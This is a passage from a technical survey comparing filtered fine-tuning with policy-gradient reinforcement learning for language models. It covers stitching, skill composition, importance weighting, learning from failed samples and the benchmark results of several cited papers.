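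These two tasks come closest to isolating stitching, but they do not isolate it completely. Passing estimates between steps also lets ILQL improve on the recorded policy repeatedly, which is useful even without stitching. The maze recordings were also poor, with about 85% of moves random and only 11% of the 1,240 runs reaching the goal. The filter therefore left fewer than 140 runs, many of which probably wandered. The scores also average over all starting positions. Separate scores for the distant starts would show much more clearly how much of the gap comes from stitching.

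In the conversation games Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the agent asks questions to identify a hidden object or city. Both value methods beat filtered cloning, but stitching is unlikely to be the reason, because the Monte Carlo method did best. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that methods like ILQL are harder to scale to tasks with more complex language.

In chess endgames, filtered cloning scored even lower than plain cloning's 35.1. Stitching probably has little to do with this either, since 93% of the recorded positions were unique, so few games could have been joined exactly. Filtering also did badly in full games of chess, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the positions in won games and those a weak player reaches.

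PPO does not need to stitch together recorded runs, because it can start from a distant position and learn a route through new attempts. A fairer comparison is with filtered cloning that also collects new runs. PPO scored higher in eight of the benchmark's ten settings, including the maze (79.7 against 57.4) and the house (87.1 against 74.5). Abdulhai and colleagues think that the filtered agent explored too little and that PPO better identified which actions had led to success. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

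*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. It estimates the value of each whole message and uses a policy gradient to train the tokens within it. On fixed recordings of Twenty Questions, where each wrong question loses 1 point, its best version scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for filtered cloning and −16.8 for plain cloning. A version that learned values in the same way but updated the policy differently scored −20, the worst possible result. The lead over filtered cloning therefore depended heavily on how the method used its values, and the experiment provides little evidence about stitching.

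With fresh runs, filtered cloning improved quickly and then stopped improving, while ArCHer kept improving. This performance gap again has several possible causes, including exploration. Filtering also has a practical advantage that the scores don't measure, since on one task filtered cloning took less than a day to train and ILQL took more than ten.

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, changed the fine-tuning loss so that a model's token probabilities represent values, which avoids adding a new, untrained part to the network. On Twenty Questions their method scored −13.1, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. On a simulated shopping site it scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for ordinary fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues argue that their method can stitch and that return-conditioned imitation in general cannot. They object that filtering discards what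 a model could learn from low-reward runs, but they did not train a filtered model for comparison, so filtering alone might have produced some or all of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Good steps in failed software runs

Software engineering is a natural place to look for stitching because a failed attempt to fix a program may contain a correct diagnosis and a good test. Current practice mostly discards such attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, removes every run with zero reward before fine-tuning, then keeps only the problems on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

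This simple filter can still produce a large gain. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran a 72-billion-parameter model ten times on each task in a set and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 runs that passed the tests. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, rose from about 11% to 20%. The original model's main fault was badly formatted commands, and the training skipped any turn that had caused a formatting error, so much of the gain may reflect better formatting. The paper also did not include a value-based model for comparison.

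*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* tried to recover the good steps from failed runs. It trained a 32-billion-parameter student model on runs from a stronger teacher, half of them successful. Another language model, the critic, marked the harmful steps in each failed run. Training kept these steps in the student's context but did not teach it to imitate them.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.0% |
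| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All 10,000 runs, without the harmful steps of failed ones | 32.2% |

Compared with training on all runs, dropping the failed runs raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and keeping their good steps raised it by 3.7. Both gains are small compared with the increase from 7.0% to 28.5% that came from imitating the teacher without any filter. Even a model trained only on failed runs solved about 28% of the tasks.

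The models in the last two rows of the table also differ in that one trained on twice as many runs as the other. A comparison on the same 5,000 failed runs avoids this problem. There, leaving out the harmful steps raised the success rate from 28.5% to 29.7%, so selecting steps does seem to help a little. But the critic was unreliable, finding only 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labelled sample. When the developers also removed the steps it marked as harmful in successful runs, the success rate fell to 29.4%.

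None of this tests stitching directly. The student could in principle have combined a good diagnosis from a failed run with a good repair from a successful one, but it could also just have learned more of the teacher's general habits. If the extra steps had let it complete tasks that were previously out of reach, we might expect it to solve more of the tasks at least once over repeated attempts. But with seven attempts per task, the models in the last two rows both solved 45.8% of tasks at least once. The good steps from failed runs made the student more reliable, with no sign that they widened the range of tasks it could solve.

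## Whether filtered models learn to combine skills

The closest counterpart to stitching within a single response is *skill composition*, in which a model that has learned two operations separately carries out one after the other. It is only a counterpart because plain text has no paths to join in the strict sense. A model may be able to do each operation alone and still fail to do them in sequence.

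Suppose a model can apply either of two functions to a string correctly 90% of the time. When a prompt asks for both, the model usually applies only one and attempts the full task just 5% of the time. Its success rate is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%. If no response passes by luck, every response the filter keeps applies both functions. A round of training that fit those responses exactly would therefore teach the model to apply both every time, at least on the prompts it trained on. It is harder to know whether a real model would learn to combine functions in general, including new functions and longer chains.

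### Composing string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by sorting its letters or removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw the definition of a single function and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned on about 116,000 examples, so the model had to memorise what each name stood for. The second stage never showed the definitions. In one version the model practised single functions, and in others it practised pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The tests used functions that the second stage had left out. The table gives the accuracies Yuan and colleagues report, by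 the number of functions in the problem.

| Second stage | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | under 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Filtered fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also helped with longer chains, which the model had never practised. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the responses to three-function problems. The filtered model mostly ignored the composition or misread which function came first. The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs never ignored the composition, and its most common error was misapplying a single function.

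The habit also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that already knew basic Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on a mix of single string functions and pairs of them raised this to 35%, although that training included no Countdown. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone raised it only to about 20%.

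The gap between 15% and 64% is large, but the two methods did not train under equal conditions. They started from the same model and used the same two-function problems, and each round of filtering drew new responses from the previous round's model. Reinforcement learning, however, refreshed its samples much more often. It generated 16 responses to each of 16 prompts, updated the model and sampled again, whereas filtering built a whole new dataset before each round of training. Filtering also used a learning rate 20 times higher. Yuan and colleagues' training details omit the number of filtering rounds and whether both methods used the same total number of samples. The experiment therefore compares two complete training setups, and some of the gap may come from filtering's use of older or fewer samples.

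Lucky passes could also have limited the filtered model's performance. One of the 25 functions removes adjacent duplicate letters, and another removes characters that are not letters. Both leave many strings unchanged, so a response that ignores them can still give the right answer. In the example with a 4% success rate, suppose forgetting a function still gives the right answer on 5% of prompts. Lucky passes would then make up 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.9 of all samples, which is also about 4%, so about half of the filtered examples would teach the model to forget a function. A policy gradient rewards these responses too, but it also penalises forgetting a function when that gives a wrong answer. The experiment did not test this possible explanation.

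### A comparison with equal samples

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe removed most of these differences in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar with 20 letters. Each rule lets the model replace a short string with one letter, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model must reduce a long string to a single letter, writing out every step.

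A response could contain at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. To solve them, the model had to merge rules into larger steps, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly, although its pretraining data contained only the single rules.

Filtered fine-tuning and GRPO, the policy-gradient method, used the same prompts, four fresh samples per prompt, the same batch size and optimizer, and the same penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Unlike GRPO, filtered fine-tuning dropped the failed samples and imitated the rest. The filtered model improved faster at first, especially on the easier problems, and then levelled off. The GRPO model kept improving and had its largest lead on the hardest problems.

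The filtered model learned to merge rules, so filtering can teach composition. But it found fewer valid merged steps than the GRPO model and reused them less. It also wrote many steps that no combination of rules allows. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so a response with an invalid step could pass, and the filtered model learned to copy that step as well as the valid ones. A verifier that checked each step might narrow the gap between the filtered and GRPO models. The model was tiny by current standards, and Abdulsalam and colleagues did not repeat the filtering comparison on a larger one.

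### Practising the parts without the whole

Other experiments used reinforcement learning to find out what training problems must contain for models to learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models were trained on mathematical skills one at a time and often scored above 69% on each, but they improved little on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills.

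In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues report results that support that reply. They used GRPO to train one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single data-structure operations, such as inserting a value into a list, and another on sequences of operations. Training on sequences also taught the single operations, but training on single operations helped little with sequences. The difference was greatest on a task that splits into branches and later merges their results. On that task, the version trained on single operations stayed close to perfect on each operation, but its accuracy on the complete task fell to almost zero as problems grew longer.

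He and colleagues explain this with a bound:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × ε

ε is the model's error rate on single operations, as they occur in its training data. C measures how poorly those data cover the situations that arise during a long task, and it is at least the number of steps. For a task of 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound can at best guarantee a failure rate of at most 20%. If some situation is ten times rarer in the training data than in the long task, C is at least 200, and the bound guarantees nothing. Errors don't build up in the other direction, from sequences to single operations. A mistake in the first step usually ruins the sequence, so a model that does well on sequences must also be good at first steps.

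Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that having the separate skills is necessary but not sufficient for learning to combine them. They invented biographies, taught some of the facts to Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and supplied others in the prompt. Each test question required facts from both sources, such as a question about the job of the business partner of a magazine's new editor. After supervised training on recalling learned facts and finding facts in the prompt as separate tasks, the model correctly answered 35% of combined questions that followed familiar patterns. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled its accuracy. The same training helped much less when a model had learned only one of the two skills.

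*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found a stricter condition. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did arithmetic in a number system with 11 arbitrarily labeled elements. In the composition test, it had to solve three to five problems in a row, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning substantially improved its performance on this test if the earlier supervised data had included chains of two problems. Without those chains, reinforcement learning did not help, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

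Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the string-function experiment, where the first stage contained no compositions. The starting difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three to five, which an unprepared model may almost never get right. When every response to a prompt fails, GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt, just as a filter keeps no responses. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found that a short supervised warm-up on examples composed from the model's own answers to simpler problems can help reinforcement learning get started, particularly when the model rarely succeeds by exploring on its own.

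Pretraining may also have given Llama some ability to compose functions from the start, since its data included a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues could control for this because they chose their model's pretraining data. The model reliably learned to merge steps only if those data often showed several reductions in a row. A control model pretrained on about as many reductions, but in shorter runs, did not learn to merge them nearly as well.

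Once a model has begun to combine skills, it can often solve problems unlike those it trained on. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers. The share of five-number puzzles that the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved within 32 attempts rose from 2% to 68%, and the share of six-number puzzles rose from 1% to 41%. In another run, they removed all puzzles built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions, from the training data, and the model still learned to use these patterns where needed.

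Some combinations stayed difficult. To write A/(B − C/D), a model has to write the division sign before it has computed the divisor. The smallest model's answers of this general form were right 61% of the time, compared with 88% for divisions with two numbers on each side.

Training on compositions also helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Adding these pairs to reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%.

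### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models by whether they solved a problem at least once in k attempts (pass@k). Reinforcement learning helped a lot when k was small, but the advantage shrank as k grew. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. If this disputed conclusion is right, filtering and reinforcement learning have similar limits, and the failure to discover new combinations is not specific to filtering.

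Some shrinkage in the gap between the base and trained models is inevitable as both get more attempts. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the trained model in 50%. With one attempt, the gap is 49 percentage points. With 256 attempts, the base model succeeds 92% of the time and the trained model practically always, so the gap is only 8 points. A shrinking gap therefore shows that the base model could already find the solution occasionally. It gives no information about problems that the base model practically never solves.

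Yuan and colleagues separated problems by the number of functions involved. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the base model and the one trained partly on pairs shrank with more attempts. On problems with five, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. They argue that earlier studies saw no new abilities because those studies trained and tested models on tasks that the base models could already do. Cheng and colleagues found a similar split. The advantage of reinforcement learning persisted even at 512 attempts if the model had learned only the separate lookups, but was gone by 32 if the model had already been fine-tuned on combined questions.

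The Countdown results are weaker evidence on this point. If all the puzzles are equally hard, a base model that solves 2% of them within 32 attempts succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts. At that rate, it would solve about 92% of them within 4,096 attempts. Park and colleagues note that the base models' scores are close to what random guessing would give. They leave open whether training created new reasoning or brought out something already present.

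Abdulsalam and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On the two hardest levels of their grammar task, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO on only the three easier levels, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned merged steps on easier problems and applied them to harder ones. The pretrained model's true success rate may not have been zero, but if it had been even one in 1,000 attempts, the model would have solved about 64% of the problems.

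The same effect appeared in Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits in too few tokens to remove one gate at a time. On four levels of increasing difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. Before training, it rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Every step in the successful solutions was valid. No training problem had required one particular shortcut, but the trained model used it in 7 of the 9 circuits where it applied. This shortcut closely resembled two that the model had practised, and the model never used one with a different structure.

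Other recent experiments suggest that the results depend on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught their model to work forwards through a calculation, backwards from its result, or both. Reinforcement learning on longer problems raised the accuracy of the model that knew both methods from 47.0% to 95.7%, largely because it learned which method suited which problem. The model that only worked forwards went from 57.0% to 58.3%. No new method emerged in any run. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* tested Qwen3-8B on a small programming language with 119 basic operations, which the model could not use before fine-tuning. The model learned to combine operations during the supervised stage, and this depended on examples that required composition.

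These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Reinforcement learning can combine familiar operations into solutions that the base model would almost never produce. It needs some successes to start from, and none of these experiments shows it creating an operation for which the base model had no components. "Reweighting" accurately describes what an exact update does to the responses to one prompt, but it leaves out generalisation, which lets a combination learned on an easy prompt work on a harder one.

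### Filtered samples and prepared solutions

Of these composition experiments, only those by Yuan and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues compared filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. When the others included a supervised comparison, they generally trained the model on solutions it had not written. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a program generated the solutions by filling in templates. The trained model did well on problems of the lengths it had practised and much worse on longer ones. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned on prepared solutions to the combined questions. Accuracy was 90% on familiar patterns and 76% on new combinations of familiar relations, such as "spouse" followed by "job". It fell to 18% when a question involved a relation absent from the training questions.

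These results should not count against filtering, because they come from training on prepared solutions. A prepared solution may be very unlike anything the model would write, so the model has to learn its wording and format as well as its reasoning, and a fixed template makes memorising easy. Filtered samples are already in the model's own style. Filtering may still generalise poorly, but these experiments cannot show whether it does.

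Next-token training also does not in itself prevent a model from learning to combine skills. Shin and colleagues trained a small transformer to find routes through one room of a grid. A program then joined the model's own routes through neighbouring rooms, and the model trained on the joined routes. They repeated this 12 times, adding a room each time. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. One that began with 79.9% reached only 19.4%, because errors in the shorter routes carried over into the longer ones. Training the model directly on its own unchecked answers to the larger grids improved it little or not at all.

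In this method, the program supplies the combination. A filter can only select combinations that the model has already produced in full, and it can also leave gaps in the training data. In another of Shin and colleagues' tasks, the model had to find the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. They joined pairs of short strings and filtered out any where a longer run crossed the join, since the composed answer would be wrong. All the remaining labels could be correct, yet accuracy approached zero on strings where the crossing run was at least three symbols longer than any run in either part.

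Filtering is therefore most likely to teach a model to combine skills when the base policy already combines them sometimes and the verifier rejects answers that skip one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the base policy probably did sometimes combine pairs of functions, yet the filtered model still reached only 15%. Repeating that run with samples as fresh and as numerous as those used for reinforcement learning, and with a check on each step, would show how much of the shortfall comes from filtering itself.

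## Repeated rounds, failed samples and the step to policy gradients

Filtered fine-tuning is already close to a policy gradient when its samples come from the current model. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, and a developer draws 100 responses from it. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, weights each response by its reward and averages over all 100. About 80 responses have a reward of 0, so only the 20 correct ones contribute to the update. Filtered fine-tuning discards the same 80 and averages over the other 20. The two updates point in the same direction, but the filtered one is five times as large.

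In general, for one prompt with success rate p,

policy gradient = p × gradient of supervised training on the successes

The success rate, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all passing responses. Next-token training on a response raises the logarithm of its probability. The gradient of the probability itself equals the probability times the gradient of that logarithm. Summing over the passing responses shows that the gradient of the success rate is p times their average log-probability gradient. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats filtered fine-tuning as a variant of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0.

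In practice, the methods still differ in how they weight prompts, whether they keep using samples after the model has changed, and whether they learn from failures.

### How much each prompt counts

The factor p matters once training mixes prompts. Pooled filtering without a cap restores this factor because each prompt supplies examples in proportion to p, so training follows the plain policy gradient. If every prompt instead gets the same total weight, as in the Uniform method of Tong and colleagues, training on fresh samples follows the gradient of log p.

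*RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference as a weight on the slope of p. The weight is 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 1/p for log p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) adds that GRPO approximately maximises arcsin(√p). GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

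| Method | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or filtering with all successes pooled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering with equal weight per prompt | 1.1 | 2 | 100 |
| GRPO | 3.3 | 2 | 10 |

Filtering is therefore not always the gentler method. With equal weight per prompt, it pushes harder on difficult prompts than either policy gradient does.

The weight of 100 requires unlimited samples. With N samples per prompt, many difficult prompts yield no success and contribute nothing, so the average weight is (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p, which never exceeds N. For p = 0.01 and 32 samples, it is about 27. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this relationship. The method averages the gradient over each prompt's successes, which is filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples and equal weight for every prompt that has a success.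 With one sample per prompt, the average gradient is the ordinary policy gradient, and as the number of samples grows, it approaches the gradient of log p.

### Old samples and a lower bound

The gradient identity holds only for samples from the current model, and after the first update the samples come from an older version. Filtered fine-tuning keeps fitting the old successes and stops when the model matches their distribution, whereas a policy gradient with fresh samples keeps updating the model for as long as it can raise the success rate.

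Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe this gap with an inequality from older work on reinforcement learning. Let u be the probability of a response under the new model divided by its probability under the base policy. The new model's success rate is then the average of u × reward over samples from the base policy. For any positive u,

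u ≥ 1 + log u

where log is the natural logarithm. Replacing u with the smaller quantity gives

new success rate ≥ p₀ × (1 + average of log u over the successes)

Here p₀ is the base policy's success rate. On the right side, training can change only the new model's average log-probability on the successes. Filtered fine-tuning maximises this average, so it maximises a lower bound on the success rate.

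Before training, u is 1 for every response and the bound equals the true success rate, so any update that raises the bound above this value must also raise the success rate. Mukherjee and colleagues prove the same bound for any non-negative reward, and note that it is likely to be loose in practice because u can be large.

An example from Qin and Springenberg shows the bound loosening. A player can pull a left lever, which succeeds half of the time, or a right lever, which always succeeds. The base policy pulls each equally often. Right pulls make up two thirds of the successes, so after an exact round of filtering, the new policy pulls the right lever two thirds of the time. The table compares the true success rate with the bound.

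| Share of right pulls | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (base policy) | 75% | 75% |
| 67% (after filtering) | 83% | 79% |
| 90% | 95% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | minus infinity |

The bound is highest at the filtered policy and then falls, even though the success rate keeps rising. It falls because the data contain successful left pulls, and as their probability approaches zero, log u decreases without limit.

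In plain text with a deterministic verifier, a loose bound does not harm an exact round. If p₀ is 1%, the bound after the round is only 5.6%, but the true success rate is 100%. The bound keeps training from reaching the best policy only when the same response sometimes passes and sometimes fails, as the left lever does.

### Reweighting the old successes

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving each success an *importance weight*, equal to its probability under a recent copy of the model being trained divided by its probability under the base policy. This applies the same inequality with the copy in place of the base policy. The bound then stays close to the true success rate, because the model never differs much from the copy.

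In the lever example, the filtered policy pulls the right lever two thirds of the time, up from one half, so right pulls get a weight of 4/3 and left pulls get 2/3. The successes contain two right pulls for every left one, and weighting makes the ratio four to one. Fitting the model to the weighted data raises the share of right pulls to 80%, and repeating the step with updated weights raises it to 89%. Each refit gives the same policy as a new round of sampling and filtering, but needs no new samples. The discarded failures still affect the result indirectly, because the base policy's probabilities reflect how often it tried each lever.

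For long responses, the weight is a product of many token ratios and can become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg limit how large or small it can get. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes another danger in a related method that weights each training example by its current probability under the model. Examples that are already likely gain weight and become likelier still, so training concentrates on fewer and fewer of them. Training on 10,000 medical questions with this method lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%. With an added penalty on KL divergence from the original model, accuracy reached 42.0%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

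The theoretical case for importance weights is weaker when a deterministic verifier grades plain text. If a round of training fits the filtered distribution exactly, it raises the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, so the weights can only shift emphasis between prompts. Any further benefit has to come from correcting an imperfect fit.

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces, with and without importance weights. The weights raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 56.7% to 66.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and barely changed on a set of 500 competition problems. Another model had written the traces, and its probabilities were unavailable, so they used the starting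 Qwen model as a stand-in for the base policy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model that trains on its own successes.

In control, where the base policy is easier to estimate, importance weights helped on some data. On three simulated locomotion datasets of mixed quality, ordinary filtered training averaged 57.6. Drawing the better trajectories more often raised this to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2, still below the 72.6 of Conservative Q-Learning. On recordings from expert policies, the weights made almost no difference. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the importance-weighted method on language models as a baseline. It trained much like the proximal method, which keeps each update small, but the proximal method performed better in the end.

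### Repeated rounds when success is partly luck

Suppose a response passes with probability r, because a judge or a tool behaves randomly. An exact round multiplies its probability by r and rescales the total to 1. After k rounds with fresh samples, a response has a probability proportional to

π₀ × rᵏ

where π₀ is its probability under the original base policy. Repetition therefore favors reliable responses more and more strongly.

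In one example, a prompt has two possible answers. The better answer passes 90% of the time and the worse one 60%, but the base policy gives the better answer only 20% of the time and the worse one 80%. Each round multiplies the ratio of better to worse answers by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The better answer's share rises to 27%, 36%, 46% and then 56%, so it becomes the more common answer after four rounds. Over those rounds, the model's success rate rises from 66% to 77%. After ten rounds, the better answer's share is 93.5%.

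Progress can be much slower when the pass rates are close. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the better one's share takes about 230 exact rounds to rise from 50% to 99%.

With a deterministic verifier, r is either 0 or 1, so rᵏ = r and one exact round would achieve everything that repeated rounds can. Real training often benefits from more rounds anyway, because each round can remove errors left by the one before, and because an improved model may solve prompts it never solved before.

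When an agent makes several decisions in a random environment, an action has no fixed r, because its value depends on how well the policy acts afterwards. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeatedly imitating trajectories in proportion to their reward still leads to the best policy if every update is exact. Filtering with a pass-or-fail reward is the special case in which the weights are 1 and 0.

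Return-conditioned imitation has no such general guarantee. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022), Štrupl and colleagues proved that a repeated version with hindsight relabelling does not converge to the best policy in many stochastic environments, and gave a very simple environment in which it diverges.

In the example with two answers, repeated rounds can make the model worse. Suppose a developer trains a model with the labels "pass" and "fail". In each round, the developer requests a pass for half of the samples and a fail for the other half, relabels every sample with its actual result, and trains on all of them. After one round, the model gives the better answer 27% of the time when asked for a pass, the same as with filtering. With further rounds, the share falls to 23%, 19% and 17%, and eventually to zero.

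The decline comes from asking the model for a "fail". These requests lead it to favor the weaker answer, which fails more often. But that answer still passes 60% of the time, and each pass is added to the training data for the "pass" label. If the developer only ever asks for the best label, as Quark does, the decline disappears and the rᵏ formula applies again.

### What failed samples add

With unlimited fresh samples, failures add nothing to a single update. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of successes and lowering the probability of failures produce the same change on average. Failures help because real batches are small. If a model usually solves a problem and a developer draws four responses, training on the filtered responses mostly reinforces whichever correct solutions were drawn. This takes probability away from everything else, including correct solutions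 that were not in the batch. Lowering the probability of a failed response frees probability for all other responses, including correct ones that were not drawn.

GRPO weights each failure most heavily on easy prompts, where another correct answer carries little information. On a prompt with a success rate of 90%, each success gets a weight of about 0.33 and each failure a weight of −3. At a success rate of 10%, the weights are 3 and about −0.33.

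Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made an early case for using failures in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data*. They found that training only on correct solutions to mathematics problems can reinforce irrelevant or wrong steps that those solutions contain. Adding incorrect solutions, with an estimate of how much each step helped or hurt, gave about the same benefit as using eight times as much synthetic data.

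Training on failures becomes risky when the samples are old, however. Le Roux and colleagues explain why with the simplest loss, which raises the log-probability of successes and lowers that of failures. Because a logarithm has no lower limit, this loss keeps improving as a failed response's probability approaches zero. Cutting that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one in a thousand, although it hardly changes what the model writes. Training can therefore keep pushing down responses that the model already almost never writes, until it damages the model. Fresh samples prevent this because they almost never contain such responses.

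Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE), gives successes their full weight, as in filtered fine-tuning, but reduces a failure's weight as it becomes less likely. A failure that is ten times less likely than when the model generated it counts a tenth as much. They trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics without refreshing the samples. As the model moved away from the policy that generated the data, REINFORCE got much worse and PPO stopped improving. DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, did better than both but still much worse than TOPR.

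Supervised training can also use failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its successes and its failures:

old policy = p × distribution of successes + (1 − p) × distribution of failures

Because the success rate and the old policy's probabilities are available, a model of the successes also implies a model of the failures. Chen and colleagues' method, negative-aware fine-tuning, applies the usual supervised loss to correct responses through the success model and to incorrect responses through the implied failure model. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, training on the failures alone would produce exactly the filtered policy. They also prove that, with a suitable weight for each prompt, the method's gradient on fresh samples is identical to GRPO's. The two methods start to differ only once the samples are old.

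### Results on mathematics benchmarks

Three groups have each compared filtering with policy gradients using the same starting model and training problems. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tuned each method separately, drew four responses to each of 1,024 prompts per round, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues trained for about 5,000 steps on roughly 17,000 problems and tested on six benchmarks. Their strongest policy-gradient baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained much smaller models on 1,800 grade-school problems and tested them on five English-language benchmarks.

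| Experiment | Before training | Filtering | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 23.6% | 52.3% | 56.3% (GRPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3B | 13.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% (GRPO) |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 31.6% | 48.3% | 51.2% (DAPO) |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen 32B | 29.6% | 52.8% | 59.9% (DAPO) |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | 32.8% | 36.0% | 37.3% (GRPO) |
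| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen 0.5B | 19.8% | 8.7% | 25.6% (GRPO) |

In the first four rows, filtering achieved 77% to 88% of the policy gradient's improvement, but these filtered models trained on a steady supply of new samples. A developer who filters one large batch and trains on it for a long time should expect a larger gap.

Xiong and colleagues closed most of the gap with GRPO without training on failed samples. They added importance weights to correct for samples that came from a slightly older version of the model, and clipped them, as PPO does, to limit each update. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.3% to 56.1%, almost the same as GRPO's, and the Llama model's from 25.9% to 27.6%. Importance weights without clipping did worse than no weights. So part of the apparent advantage of policy gradients comes from how they handle slightly old samples.

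The filtered models also improved faster than the GRPO models at first, then slowed down after about 100 rounds. By then their *entropy*, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, had dropped sharply. Xiong and colleagues think the models were no longer trying enough different solutions. When the team loosened the upper limit on the updates, the Llama model kept a higher entropy and did better late in training. Chen and colleagues also saw entropy fall under filtering, while it rose under DAPO and their own method.

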